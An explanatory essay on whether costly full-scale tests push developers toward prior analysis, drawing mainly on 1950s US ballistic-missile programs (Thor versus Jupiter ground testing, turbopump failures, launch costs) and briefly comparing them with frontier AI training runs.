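# How the cost of each test pushes developers from trial and error toward prior analysis: ballistic missiles and frontier AI

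## What does it mean to say that expensive tests force developers to analyse first?

Engineers can find faults in a new machine by operating it until something breaks and then repairing the cause. They can also look for faults beforehand, by testing parts of the machine, calculating how it will behave, or working through the ways it could do harm. Most projects do both, but the balance varies between industries and periods. One common explanation is that developers have more reason to look for faults beforehand when every test of the complete machine is expensive.

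Ballistic missiles are the usual example. A ballistic missile is a rocket-powered weapon that fires its engines for the first minutes of flight and then coasts to its target. In the 1950s the United States began building intercontinental missiles to carry nuclear warheads, and every test flight used up a missile. A full-scale training run for one of the most capable AI systems can now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so AI developers may face the same pressure to analyse before they test.

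The claim is that when each full-scale trial costs more, a developer can afford fewer of them and so must find faults before the trial instead of during it. Cost here means the total cost of a lost trial, which is the price of the test article (the thing being tested, such as a missile or a trained model) plus launch or computing services, any damage, and the resulting delay.

A short test program can miss faults that a longer one would catch. If a fault occurs at random on one flight in twenty, engineers have a better than 99 percent chance of seeing it in a hundred flights. In ten flights the chance is about 40 percent, so more often than not the fault will go unseen in testing and turn up in service. More common faults appear sooner, but if each appearance destroys a vehicle, a design with a dozen of them is very expensive to debug by flying.

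When each test becomes more expensive, developers run fewer tests only if their budget does not rise with the price. Running fewer tests leads them to analyse first only if some cheaper method can find the same faults.

### Fly-fix-fly, and why it suited aircraft

The older way of working is known as fly-fix-fly, a name that comes from aviation. *The History of System Safety*, the opening chapter of a textbook, describes the cycle. Designers built an aircraft using the best knowledge they had, pilots flew it until a problem appeared or it crashed, and engineers fixed the problem and sent it up again. Nancy Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, describes a more organised version, in which investigators reconstructed the cause of an accident, engineers acted to prevent a repetition, and the lesson eventually entered standards and regulations. The method worked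 well at preventing a second accident with the same cause but offered little protection against the first.

Early aviators had no real alternative to trial and error. Leveson (2020) points out in *Safety III* that experiment is the only way to learn about a technology before much science exists to describe it, and that fly-fix-fly was common before aerodynamics developed.

Aircraft also made the method affordable, because the same machine could fly many times. The historian Stephen Johnson describes in *The Secret of Apollo* how the US Army Air Corps bought aircraft between the world wars. A contractor built one prototype, the X-model, and the Air Corps flew it and recommended changes. The contractor then built a second, the Y-model, for another round of flights and changes before starting production. A few prototypes could each make dozens or hundreds of flights. Aircraft also fly slowly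 enough for a pilot to correct many deviations, so pilots could often land after a fault and report it to the engineers, and the military built its system for reporting problems around them.

Leveson cites a count of 7,715 aircraft that the US Air Force lost between 1952 and 1966, in accidents that killed 8,547 people. Still, most flights returned with the aircraft and someone aboard who could report what had happened, and a test that found nothing wrong cost little more than fuel and wear.

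Trial and error also works better when designs change slowly, whatever the price of a test. Leveson attributes the success of careful fly-fix-fly in commercial aviation partly to how slowly airliner designs change. Lessons from one aircraft still apply to the next. When each design is new, much of what engineers learn from an accident may not apply to the next design.

Missile developers lost nearly all of these advantages. Johnson writes that every test needed a new missile, so the Air Force had to set up a production line before it could test at all. There was also no pilot aboard to save the vehicle. Early rockets couldn't have lifted one, and a pilot couldn't have reacted in time anyway, because unstable combustion in a rocket engine develops within tens of milliseconds and an explosion can follow 100 to 500 milliseconds later. To find out what had happened, engineers relied on telemetry,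 measurements that the missile radioed to the ground for as long as its transmitter survived the shaking.

Johnson concludes that because of the high cost and "nonreturn" of each missile and spacecraft, "virtually every possible means of ground verification paid off" by helping engineers avoid flight failures that were costly and hard to analyse.

The claim that expensive tests force developers to analyse first combines two reasons. The first is the money lost in each test. The expected loss on an aircraft's test flight is the price of the aircraft multiplied by a modest chance of crashing, whereas a missile is lost on every flight. The second is that a missile that has blown up over the ocean leaves little evidence of why it failed. Some of the pressure toward ground testing in missile programs would therefore have remained even if missiles had been cheap.

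### Three kinds of prior analysis

Prior analysis means any work that developers do before the full-scale trial to find faults. The term covers three rather different activities.

**Cheaper partial tests** expose part of the machine, or the whole machine in an artificial setting, to some of the conditions it will face in use. Rocket engines shake everything attached to them, so engineers in the 1950s bolted electronic components to vibrating "shake tables" and rejected the ones that failed. A fault that could have destroyed a missile in flight ruined only one component on the table.

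Such tests could not reveal every fault. Johnson notes that engineers had to fly a missile to test for certain vibrations, which were caused by fuel sloshing in emptying tanks and fuel lines. *The Experimental Determination of Guided Missile Reliability*, a 1954 paper, concluded more broadly that no laboratory procedure could practically establish a missile's reliability, because a missile meets many kinds of stress at once. A program of test flights, it argued, could yield useful estimates. If that was right, engineers could use ground tests to remove faults but still had to fly missiles to learn how often they would work.

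**Prediction from models** means calculating how a design will perform instead of testing it. In the mid-1950s, the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, the Air Force's engineering adviser, re-examined the design of the Atlas intercontinental missile before it had flown. Working with outside scientists, the company found that a blunt nose cone would weigh about 3,500 pounds instead of 7,000. A lighter load needs a smaller rocket, so the required weight of the whole vehicle fell from 460,000 to 240,000 pounds and the number of engines from five to three.

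Rocket engineers met the limits of prediction early. Small disturbances in the flow of burning fuel can grow in ways that the mathematics of the time handled badly, so engineers found workable shapes for combustion chambers mostly by trying them. According to Johnson, the Atlas managers could not predict which parts of their design would work, and one of their responses was to start a second missile, the two-stage Titan, as a backup. Developers facing costly uncertainty therefore have options besides analysis, such as developing two designs if someone will pay for both.

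**Hazard analysis** is a systematic search, before operation, for the ways a system could cause harm. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) describes a case from the PAVE LOW helicopter. A safety engineer found that a loss of voltage in one radar circuit would trigger a command to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. The engineer then checked two other aircraft types that used the same system, and the Air Force barred all of them from certain low-level missions until engineers had corrected the fault. Test flights could have gone on for years without that circuit losing voltage at low altitude.

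Hazard analysis differs from the other two because it examines how the machine might harm people and property. Engineers use a shake table or a weight calculation to find out whether the machine will perform, but a machine that performs can still cause harm. Leveson stresses that serious accidents have happened while every component was working as specified.

High test costs could lead developers to do a great deal of partial testing and prediction but no hazard analysis. A developer who worries only about wasting an expensive trial has reason to run partial tests and make predictions, because they raise the chance that the trial will succeed. Hazard analysis helps with that only when the harm would also ruin the trial, as an explosion on the launch pad would. If the harm would come later or fall on someone else, the cost of the trial gives the developer no particular reason to look for it.

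### The trial in AI development

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that developers adjust through training. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection of examples. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills, for instance by rewarding good answers or successful work on practice tasks. During training, developers save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which they can restart if something goes wrong. The final training run, which follows many experiments, produces a model meant for release.

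For AI, the expensive trial is the training run. Once a model is trained, its developers can copy it and test it thousands of times for a small fraction of what it cost to make, which nobody could do with a missile. All three kinds of prior analysis have counterparts in AI. Developers can train small models to try out an idea, which is a cheaper partial test. They can fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a large model's performance from the results of smaller ones. And they can ask before training what harm the finished model might do. In narrow financial terms, a training run is wasted if the prediction of performance fails, but not if the model performs very well and is also dangerous.

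### What would count as evidence

If the claim is true, developers should do more analysis beforehand as trials become more expensive, and drift back toward trial and error as trials become cheap. There is a hint of the second effect in Buse and Kraus (2022), which explicitly recommends fly-fix-fly for small uncrewed aircraft as a way to save time and money. Kraus leads flight safety for uncrewed aircraft in Boeing's test organisation, so the recommendation is unlikely to come from ignorance of hazard analysis. If the lessons are then applied to a larger aircraft, the same flights also serve as a cheaper partial test of that aircraft. However, this is only one paper, and it recommends the practice without measuring how many developers follow it.

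Expensive programs that keep learning by losing vehicles would count against the claim, and some missile programs did this. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's intercontinental missile effort, drove it "with little heed to cost", in Johnson's words. Trevor Gardner, the official who championed the program with him, described the policy as "We have to buy time with money." Time's *A Decade of Deadly Birds* recounts that five Atlas firings in a row failed at one point in 1959. A few years later, Time's *The Lesson* listed 18 successes, four partial successes and six failures for the newer Minuteman, and 45, 15 and four for Titan, a total of 92 test flights for two missile types.

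Those figures most strongly challenge the first link in the chain, because a government that believes it is in a race for survival may build many missiles even if each one is expensive. They are weaker evidence against the second link, because the same programs also tested on the ground, and we can't tell from the number of failures how many more missiles the engineers would have lost without those tests.

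The claim would also be weaker if analysis spread for reasons other than the cost of tests. *The History of System Safety* attributes the abandonment of fly-fix-fly in nuclear weapons and space travel to the consequences of an accident, and does not mention the price of a test. Leveson gives both reasons, writing that the US Department of Defense came to see the method as too costly and, for nuclear weapons, unacceptable. The Air Force Safety Agency traces organised safety analysis to dissatisfaction with fly-fix-fly for aircraft in the 1940s, which doesn't fit well with an account that starts with missiles. Better science could also have played a part, by letting engineers calculate things they previously couldn't. Finally, Johnson reports that Congress in the 1960s tolerated high costs in space programs but not unpredictable costs or spectacular failures, which suggests that embarrassment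 explains part of the change usually attributed to expense.

Expensive machines are often also dangerous and conspicuous, so these explanations mostly predict the same behaviour. They predict different behaviour for a costly uncrewed rocket that can fail over empty ocean without hurting anyone, or for a cheap system whose failure could kill many people, so cases like these are more informative.

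## What did it cost to lose a test missile in the 1950s?

In 1960 the Air Force told a Senate subcommittee that a typical production Atlas cost $1.9 million and a typical Thor $0.7 million. Thor was a smaller missile, with a range of 1,500 nautical miles, which the Air Force built partly from Atlas components so that it could have missiles on overseas bases sooner. The prices appear in *Findings Resulting From Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (December 1960), a report on the Atlas, Titan and Thor programs by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The Air Force had withheld many records from the auditors and disagreed with their conclusions, though it offered no detailed corrections.

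These prices probably understate the loss from a failed early test, because the first missiles of a type cost much more than later ones. The Navy Special Projects Office's *A Comparison of the Polaris and Hardened and Dispersed Minuteman Weapons Systems* (1961) cites an Air Force figure of $3.6 million for the first full-scale development Minuteman. The Air Force expected to pay $2.2 million for the first production missile and $1.1 million for the hundredth. The Navy office, which was promoting its own submarine-launched missile, Polaris, thought the forecasts for later missiles were far too low but accepted the $3.6 million figure. If Atlas prices fell at all steeply, an early Atlas cost well over $1.9 million.

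Engineers could make a test flight cheaper by launching less than a complete missile. In the House hearing *Missile Procurement, Air Force* (1961), the Titan program's director described a launch from an underground silo that month. His team had filled the second stage with water instead of paying for a working one, because the test concerned only the missile's exit from the silo. The Army used an older missile to test parts for a newer one. *History of the Redstone Missile System* (Bullard, 1965) reports that 25 of the 37 short-range Redstones the Army flew for research and development gathered data for Jupiter, the Army's counterpart to Thor.

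### Preparing and launching a Thor

The Air Force also paid a contractor to prepare and launch each missile. In June 1956 Thor's main contractor, Douglas Aircraft, proposed to launch 47 missiles by the end of June 1958, and the Air Force agreed to an estimated cost of $6.5 million, or about $138,000 a launch. That is too low to have included the missiles themselves. By the deadline Douglas had spent $9.6 million and launched 16 missiles, an average of $600,000 a launch.

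The $600,000 is somewhat too high for one launch, because Douglas had also spent money assembling a launch team and working on missiles that had not yet flown. The Air Force then authorised about $10 million more for the remaining 31. On that budget the whole program would have averaged about $420,000 a launch, three times the original estimate, but it went over budget again before finishing in December 1959. Launching a Thor cost nearly as much as building one, and together the two bring the cost of a lost missile to between $1.1 million and $1.3 million, before any damage or delay.

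GAO traced much of the overspending to work on missiles that had already reached Florida. Douglas had expected to launch each one within 60 days of delivery, but the 19 Thors that flew in 1958 took an average of 137 days to prepare. Each needed 14,300 hours of labour instead of the 6,000 Douglas had forecast. The Air Force surveyed eight Thors and counted an average of 876 separate jobs per missile, and the project office attributed three quarters of them to modifications and instrument changes.

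Many of these changes came from earlier tests. When a flight or ground test revealed a fault, engineers had to correct it on every missile already built, and some Thors arrived as much as six months before launch. The cost of a failure therefore included repairs to the missiles still awaiting launch. Douglas could have made the changes more cheaply at its factory in California, but it kept modifying missiles after shipping them, largely at premium wages.

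### Why launch stands limited the rate of testing

A long-range missile can fly only from a test range with launch stands, a safe stretch of ocean, and stations that track the missile and record its radio signals. Thor and Atlas flew out over the Atlantic from Cape Canaveral in Florida, and the longest regular Atlas tests covered 5,500 nautical miles. The Air Force historian Mark Cleary writes in *The 6555th's Role in the Development of Ballistic Missiles* that the Atlas flight schedule depended on finishing the facilities at the Cape. By the end of 1956 these included two launch pads, a storage building, a guidance facility and a data station.

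The range also supplied a safety officer who could destroy a missile by radio. When the first Atlas lost thrust about 24 seconds into its flight in June 1957 and began to loop, the officer blew it up. GAO records that a safety officer also destroyed a Thor that year, 35 seconds into its flight, because the range equipment gave a faulty reading.

Thor had three launch stands. Explosions damaged a stand twice in 1957, leaving it empty for about two months the first time and almost three months the second. During each repair, the program lost at least a third of its launching capacity, so an explosion on the ground set the program back more than one in the air, even if the missiles were identical.

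Buying more Thors would not have solved this problem for the Air Force. The stock of missiles at the Cape had reached 11 by December 1958, while launches in the first year and a half averaged about one a month, although the plan called for more than two. Redstone testing was limited by production instead. According to Bullard, the factory produced one missile a month from January 1956 and two a month from that September, so engineers could not have flown them much faster even with more stands.

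Adding launch pads seems to have helped Atlas fly more often. In 1957 the program launched only three missiles, all from the same pad and about three months apart. In the second half of 1958 it had four pads in use and launched nine. Better missiles and a more experienced crew may explain some of the increase.

At one launch a month, engineers learned slowly how reliable a missile was. Lieutenant Colonel J. W. Anderson of the Strategic Air Command, which would have fired the missiles in a war, gave a conference of manufacturers some examples in *What Reliability Means to SAC* (1960). He calculated that if five of ten test missiles succeed, the true reliability could lie anywhere between 27 and 73 percent, at 80 percent confidence. A program launching monthly would need most of a year to run those ten tests.

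Testing too few missiles could cost more than further tests would. In another of Anderson's examples, eight of twenty test missiles succeed. Cautious planners would then assume a reliability of only 25 percent and aim ten missiles at each target for about a 95 percent chance of destroying it. If further tests showed that the true figure was 40 percent, six missiles would be enough. The four extra missiles would cost $7.6 million per target at the price of a production Atlas. Anderson called it "a false economy" to spend too little on demonstrating reliability.

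Engineers needed time to study each flight, so they did not always learn faster by launching more often. According to GAO, the Army controlled the pace of Jupiter launches so that it could analyse each one and make any necessary changes to the next missile before shipping it to the Cape. Its Jupiters generally flew within a month of arriving. More stands would have been of limited use to such a program.

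### Were missiles becoming more expensive?

The available prices do not show that later missiles cost more than earlier ones. Later missiles should have cost more if rising prices drove developers away from trial and error. The Thor and Atlas figures below come from the Air Force's 1960 testimony, and the others from the Navy Special Projects Office.

| Missile | Price | Which missiles the price covers |
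|---|---|---|
| Thor | $0.7 million | Typical production missile |
| Atlas | $1.9 million | Typical production missile |
| Polaris | $1.1 million | Average of the first 800, Navy estimate |
| Minuteman | $3.6 million | First full-scale development missile |
| Minuteman | $1.1 million | Hundredth production missile, Air Force forecast |
| Minuteman | $2.2 million | Average of the first 800, Navy estimate |

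All these figures date from 1960 or 1961, so inflation hardly affects the comparison. They do not cover the German V-2, the Redstone or the Titan II, so we cannot tell from them whether prices had risen steeply before Thor and Atlas.

Thor and Atlas both first flew in 1957, but Atlas cost more because it had a longer range and weighed more than twice as much. Minuteman came later. The Air Force memorandum *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958) called Atlas and Titan "expensive and complex" and predicted that a simpler, less expensive Minuteman would start to replace them in 1963. Even the Navy's higher estimate would make Minuteman only slightly more expensive than Atlas, and the Navy office was arguing against buying Minuteman.

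Each missile was also a small part of its program's cost. The encyclopedia entry *Atlas A* puts the development of all the Atlas missiles at $2.23 billion and the price of one at $1.8 million in 1965 dollars, so one missile cost less than a thousandth as much as development. Installing the missiles was also expensive. *Vulnerability of Atlas Missile Sites* (Watters, 1959) cites an estimate of $144 million for a squadron of nine Atlases in separate protected sites, which is $16 million per missile, or more than eight times the missile's own price.

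Some published prices are much higher because they include a share of development. Brookings' *What Nuclear Weapons Delivery Systems Really Cost* gives $33.5 million, in 1996 dollars, for each Minuteman III, a later version, which covers research and testing as well as production. That is a reasonable measure of what the country paid for its missiles, but it overstates the cost of a failed test, because when a test missile exploded, the Air Force had to replace the missile but did not have to repeat the research behind its design.

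The lost missiles therefore made up a small share of the program's cost. General Thomas Gerrity, commander of the Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division, told the House hearing that 38 of 231 Atlas, Titan, Minuteman and Thor launches had failed completely. At $1.9 million each, those 38 missiles would have cost about $72 million, or roughly 1 percent of the $7 billion or so that the Air Force had committed to its ballistic missiles by May 1960. At $3.6 million each, the price of the first Minuteman, the share would still have been only about 2 percent.

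### Comparing the missile with the delay

GAO put spending on the whole Air Force ballistic missile program at about $2 billion a year, or $5.5 million a day. One day's spending would have bought nearly three Atlases or almost eight Thors.

This figure is an upper bound on what a day's delay to one missile cost the government. The $2 billion paid for several missile types as well as their factories and bases, and most of that work continued when an Atlas or a Thor failed. A narrower measure is the $7.75 million that the Air Force budgeted for the extra year of Thor flight tests, or about $650,000 a month. At that rate, a month's delay that idled only the launch team cost about as much as one Thor, while a month's delay to the entire program would have cost $167 million. The true cost depended on how many people had to wait, and for most failures it was probably much closer to the lower figure.

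Some failures did delay more than the launch team's work. According to Cleary, six of the eight Atlas test missiles launched in the first half of 1959 failed to meet most of their objectives, which delayed the missile's entry into service by 60 days. The six missiles cost $11.4 million at production prices. The Air Force spent an average of about $330 million on ballistic missiles every 60 days. If the delay wasted even 4 percent of that, it cost more than the missiles.

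None of these sums includes the military value of having missiles sooner, which the program's leaders rated so highly that they made it policy to spend more money to save time. But there were limits to what the Air Force would pay. In March 1959 its missile division recommended switching to fuels that could stay in a Titan's tanks, which would let crews launch much faster. Headquarters did not approve the change until November, and the first squadron with the new missile was delayed by five months. Officials told GAO informally that the main obstacle was finding the $163 million for the change.

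In 1958 the Army and the Air Force had to choose between risking more missiles and delaying their programs, and they chose differently. Atlas, Thor and Jupiter all used nearly identical turbopumps, the machines that feed propellant to the engine, and the pumps were failing in flight. The Army postponed its next Jupiter launch from February to May while engineers found the cause and modified the pumps. The Air Force kept flying, and in May it approved stronger bearing retainers for engines still in production but did not recall those already delivered. Its missile division argued that suspending flights would delay an operational missile, which would be a mistake without strong evidence that an unusually high share of flights would fail.

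The Air Force then lost a Thor in August and an Atlas in September to turbopump failures in engines that lacked the new retainers. The Thor was meant to launch the first American lunar probe. At production prices, the two missiles together cost $2.6 million, about what the program spent in half a day. If recalling the engines would have delayed the whole program by more than half a day, the decision to keep flying made financial sense.

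GAO argued that the Air Force could have recalled the engines without delaying any flights. Modifying an engine took about a month, so the Air Force could have sent back the engines of missiles due to fly in July or later while the others continued on schedule. The Air Force did recall the engines after the September failure. The work on each Thor engine took an average of 31 days, and no more turbopumps failed in flight.

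An urgent schedule can therefore lead developers either to analyse first or to keep testing. A failed flight may delay a program for months, but so may the work needed to prevent it. Prior analysis has the clearest advantage when engineers can do it on missiles that would otherwise be waiting for a launch stand.

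## Did testing on the ground first save missiles? Thor and Jupiter, 1957–58

In March 1955 the commander of the Air Research and Development Command, which developed the Air Force's missiles, set a policy, quoted by GAO, that "flight tests with expensive missiles cannot be justified" until captive tests have given "reasonable assurance of success". In a captive test, engineers hold a complete missile down on a ground stand, fire its engines at full thrust and run its other systems in roughly the same order as in flight.

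The commander reasoned that because a missile's subsystems work in series, the failure of any one of them loses the missile. If a missile has twenty subsystems and each works 95 percent of the time, all twenty will work on only about 36 percent of flights. Nobody can repair a missile after launch. The commander also argued that missiles lost through too little ground testing could cost far more than the test stands.

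A representative of Ramo-Wooldridge, the Air Force's engineering adviser, added that engineers can usually repair and reuse a missile after a failed captive test, attach better instruments, and repeat the test when they like. The main limitation is that a missile fixed to the ground is not exposed to the effects of moving through the air and into space.

So almost two years before Thor first flew, the Air Force had adopted the argument that expensive missiles call for ground testing. The Thor program then launched 14 missiles before it completed a full-length captive test of its own.

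### Why Thor flew before its captive tests

The Air Force's first plan for Thor, dated November 1955, described a "maximum risk program", which its planners defined as one that accepts a later date for a highly reliable missile to get an earlier demonstration. They wrote that if early flights caused no such delay, the program would not deserve the word "risk", because flying early would be the best way to reach a reliable missile. Even this plan scheduled the first captive firing two months before the first flight.

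The Air Force then asked three aircraft companies for their own schedules. The companies proposed first flights between September 1956 and March 1957. Two of them planned to ship missiles straight from the factory to the launch site and fire them only briefly before launch. The third wanted to send them through a captive test area on the way. The evaluators called the third company's approach "conservative" and unsuited to a maximum-risk program, although they thought all three companies' dates were probably too optimistic.

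Douglas Aircraft won the Thor contract, and the Air Force approved a schedule that put the first flight in December 1956, seven months earlier than originally planned and five months before the first scheduled captive firing. Meanwhile, the test stands fell behind schedule.

| Step | Plan of November 1955 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First captive test stand ready | March 1957 | January 1958 |
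| First full-length captive test | May 1957 | May 1958 |
| First flight attempt | July 1957 | January 1957 |

The stands were late partly because of money. In December 1955, officials at Air Force headquarters limited Thor's initial funding to $4 million. They also decided not to let Douglas build its own test facilities until the company reported that it was losing time without them. Douglas and the Air Force spent much of 1956 negotiating over who would pay for the stands in California. The last dispute was over $252,530 of equipment, about a third of the price of one Thor. The equipment would lose much of its value if removed.

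Douglas had specifications for the parts with the longest delivery times in June 1956 but did not order them until the Air Force approved a facilities contract in December. Douglas had earlier been slow to hire designers for the stands, which the Air Force said was mainly because the technical requirements took time to settle. GAO doubted this, because Douglas had hired designers three months sooner for stands on Air Force bases, where the Air Force had already agreed to pay.

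The high price of missiles was a reason to build test stands, but the stands also cost money and had to be paid for first. Officials who wanted to limit spending in 1955 could reduce it immediately by spending less on a stand. The missiles that the stand might have saved would not fly for at least another year.

### Fourteen Thors and eight Jupiters

The Army was developing Jupiter for the same range as Thor and test-fired each Jupiter on a ground stand before launching it. GAO compared the two programs through May 1958, when Thor finally had its first full-length captive test.

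| Result | Thor | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|
| Exploded on the launch stand | 4 | 0 |
| Destroyed by the range safety officer | 2 | 0 |
| Exploded or broke up in flight | 1 | 2 |
| Ended early | 3 | 2 |
| Flew for the full duration | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 8 |

Half the Jupiters flew for the full duration, compared with 29 percent of the Thors. GAO wrote that the results "appear to show conclusively" the value of complete captive testing before flight.

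With so few missiles, "conclusively" is too strong. If captive testing made no difference and chance alone decided which eight of the 22 missiles flew for the full duration, at least four of the eight would be Jupiters about 29 percent of the time. The stand explosions are somewhat better evidence, since all four would be Thors by chance about 14 percent of the time. Statisticians usually require a figure below 5 percent to call a difference significant, and neither result meets that threshold. If both services had launched twice as many missiles with the same proportions, the figure for explosions would have been below 2 percent.

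The two services' ground tests also differed less than GAO's wording suggests. Thirteen of the 14 Thors had been fired on the launch stand for 5 to 12.5 seconds before launch, and the other one exploded. According to Cleary, crews at Cape Canaveral ran engine checks and static firings on almost every missile before launch day. The Army's "full-duration" firings lasted only 25 to 30 seconds, whereas a full captive run for Thor was supposed to last 160 seconds. The Jupiters were therefore fired for perhaps three or four times as long as the Thors, on a better-instrumented stand, but neither missile had run on the ground for close to the length of a flight.

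Thor's failures suggest that firings like the Army's would have caught only some of the faults. Cleary records that the first Thor fell back and exploded in January 1957 when a liquid oxygen valve failed just after lift-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964) attributes the explosion to contaminated propellant. If so, firing the same missile earlier with clean propellant would not have prevented the loss, though a crew that had fuelled several missiles for captive tests might have handled the propellant better.

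The third Thor's fuel tank burst five minutes before its planned launch. A similar accident could have happened on a captive stand, where engineers would have learned the same thing without putting a launch pad out of use. Other Thors failed well into flight. One lost control and broke up after about 95 seconds, and another lost power to its guidance system after 107 seconds. A 160-second captive run might have exposed the power fault, but a 30-second run would have ended too soon. No ground test would have saved the second Thor, which the safety officer destroyed because of the range's faulty reading.

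Captive tests did not protect the first two Jupiters either. According to the Army's *History of the Jupiter Missile System* (1962), one suffered from heating at its tail and the other from propellant sloshing in its tanks. The sloshing began when the missile tilted toward its target, which it could not do on a test stand. To study the problem on the ground, the engineers then mounted the middle section of a Jupiter on a railway flat car and reproduced the forces that flight would put on the tanks. They tried several kinds of baffle until they found two that worked. The next Jupiter flew successfully in May 1957.

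### What else could explain the difference

The Army had a large head start. According to the Army history, many Jupiter parts were improved versions of Redstone parts, and the Redstone was "the key to the JUPITER success story". The Army flew 25 Redstones to gather data for Jupiter, and rated 20 of the flights as successes, two as partial successes and three as failures. It also launched three modified Redstones to test a scale-model nose cone.

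Thor also borrowed from another missile, taking its engine, guidance and nose cone designs from Atlas. But Atlas did not fly until June 1957, five months after Thor, so Thor's engineers, unlike Jupiter's, did not inherit a record of how those designs behaved in flight.

Given those Redstone flights, it is hard to say that the Army replaced flight tests with ground tests. It flew missiles often, but many of them were Redstones, which were smaller than Jupiter and already in production. These flights were cheaper partial tests, and they may have contributed more to Jupiter's results than the captive firings did.

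The Army also had a static test stand by the time the Jupiter program began, so its policy of testing first did not require Jupiter to wait for construction. Bullard reports that engineers at Redstone Arsenal had put a static test tower at the top of their list of construction projects in 1951. Earlier missile programs had paid for the stand.

Thor's later results are compatible with GAO's view but don't settle the question. Cleary counts 28 launches in the main Thor test series from November 1958 to the end of 1959, and 22 of them (79 percent) met their objectives. According to the Army history, the Army rated 22 of its 29 Jupiter development flights (76 percent) as successes. Thor had caught up by the time it had captive tests, but by then its developers had also had nearly two years of flights to learn from. The services also graded their own missiles and may not have used the same standard.

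### The turbopump failures

Thor, Jupiter and Atlas shared nearly the same turbopump, so its failures offer a closer comparison than the launch totals.

The first warning came in mid-1957, when the engine manufacturer, Rocketdyne, took apart some Thor engines after ground test firings and found that bearings in the pump's gearbox had slid out of position. The Air Force told the company to look for a remedy and kept flying the missile. In October a Thor's engine shut down early. Investigators later traced the failure to the pump but did not determine exactly what had gone wrong in it.

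On 26 November 1957 a Jupiter lost thrust after 101 seconds. The Army put extra instruments on the next missile's pump, and that missile failed in much the same way on 18 December. The measurements suggested that the gearbox was at fault. Both missiles had been through captive firings on the ground before launch.

The Army stopped flying Jupiters and, in February 1958, began running gearboxes in a chamber at Huntsville, Alabama, that reproduced the low pressure of high altitude. Rocketdyne ran similar tests at its own laboratory. Engineers found that above about 90,000 feet the low pressure made the lubricating oil foam. The foaming oil carried away less heat, and the bearings failed. The captive firings took place at ordinary air pressure, which would explain why they had not exposed the fault.

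The Army also used the chamber to test retainers, rings that stop the gearbox bearings from sliding. Gearboxes with retainers ran successfully in a number of tests, while several standard ones failed. On 17 March the Army decided to fit retainers to all its Jupiter pumps, including those Rocketdyne had already delivered. The work took an average of 16 days per pump at the factory. The Army also pressurised the gearboxes, changed the oil and strengthened some of the shafts. A modified Jupiter flew successfully on 18 May 1958, and none of the next ten had a turbopump failure.

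The Air Force had a chance to fit retainers earlier. Rocketdyne proposed them for some new Thor engines on 7 February, but an Air Force representative sent the proposal back because it came without test data. In April the Air Force made the changes that did not require returning engines to the factory, including pressurising the gearboxes and using an oil that foamed less. The turbopump still failed on a Thor with a pressurised gearbox on 23 April. Rocketdyne concluded that the engine frame had bent in flight and strained the pump's turbine, so the pump had more than one weakness.

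On 12 May Army engineers reviewed their results with the Air Force and its contractors. The Air Force still fitted retainers only to new engines, partly because its missile division considered the evidence about the bearings inconclusive. No Thor or Atlas flight had yet had a confirmed bearing failure, and with proper lubrication Rocketdyne's pumps had run for more than 117 hours on the ground without one. The ground running was weak evidence that the bearings would survive in flight, because the Army had just shown that lubrication could break down at high altitude.

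After the April failure, the Air Force had ten flights in a row without losing a turbopump, and for a while it appeared to be right. But only six of those flights lasted beyond the point at which earlier pumps had failed. If a pump had a one-in-six chance of failing on a flight of that length, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of six flights in a row without a pump failure. The Air Force then lost a Thor on 17 August and an Atlas on 18 September. Recovering much of a missile lost at sea was unlikely, but enough of the Thor's pump was recovered for engineers to identify a failed bearing.

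The Army's ten flights after the repair would also be fairly weak evidence by themselves. But its engineers did not have to rely on them, because in the altitude tests they had reproduced the failure and watched the retainers prevent it. Neither a captive firing nor a run of successful launches could have shown them that. But the Army began the altitude tests only after it had lost two missiles, and it needed the measurements from the second to know where to look.

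### Did flying first get Thor into service sooner?

The planners' definition of maximum risk gave priority to an early demonstration, but the missile division later defended continuing to fly as a way to avoid delaying an operational missile. Thor's record is relevant to both aims.

Jupiter succeeded first, in May 1957, two months after its first launch attempt. Thor's first attempt came in January, but it did not have a fully successful flight until 20 September. The original plan was to begin flying Thor in July, after captive testing on the ground, so even with the earlier start, its first success came about two months after flights had been due to begin. The planned July flight might well have failed too, and by September the engineers had learned from four earlier attempts.

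By 1957 the Air Force had a reasonable case for flying Thor anyway, because the test stands were so late that strictly applying the 1955 policy would have kept the missile on the ground until mid-1958. GAO's criticism applies most strongly to the decisions of 1955 and 1956, when the Air Force could still have had the stands ready before the missile.

Thor was ahead on the second aim. In November 1957 the Defense Department ordered the Air Force to deploy both missiles and have the first units ready by December 1958. Cleary writes that Thors began arriving in Britain in September 1958. The Royal Air Force took over the first squadron in June 1959, six months after the target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Italian air force received its first Jupiter launch position about a year later, on 11 July 1960, and its last in June 1961, according to the Army history. A Jupiter squadron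 in Turkey followed in March 1962, according to the National Security Archive.

Most of that lead had little to do with testing. Britain agreed to take Thor in February 1958, but Jupiter had no host country. American officials discussed the missile with France, which did not take part, and according to the Army history, the deployment date slipped through 1958 while they looked for a site. Italy did not sign a technical agreement until August 1959. The Army had started delivering operational Jupiters on 28 August 1958, a few days before Thors reached Britain, and from August to November it reported that it would have enough missiles for a December deployment. The Defense Department slowed the deliveries because there was nowhere to put the missiles.

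These reports came from the Army, which was competing with the Air Force and never had to meet the December date. The Army's engineers used the extra time to work on remaining engine problems, and the Army history acknowledges that, even with an agreement in place, late changes to the launch equipment could also have delayed deployment. Jupiter might have missed the target by some months. But there is little sign that the three-month pause for turbopump tests, or the captive firings before every launch, made it later than Thor.

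George Mueller, who worked on the Air Force missiles at Ramo-Wooldridge and later ran NASA's human spaceflight program, remained proud of how fast Thor was developed. In *Interview Transcript* (1998), he recalled that the team went from idea to first flight in a year and had Thors in England within two. "Of course, the first vehicle blew up", he added. His two-year figure is too short, since Douglas received its contract in December 1955 and the missiles reached Britain nearly three years later. Thor was still developed very quickly, but so was Jupiter.

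### Which way the schedule pushed

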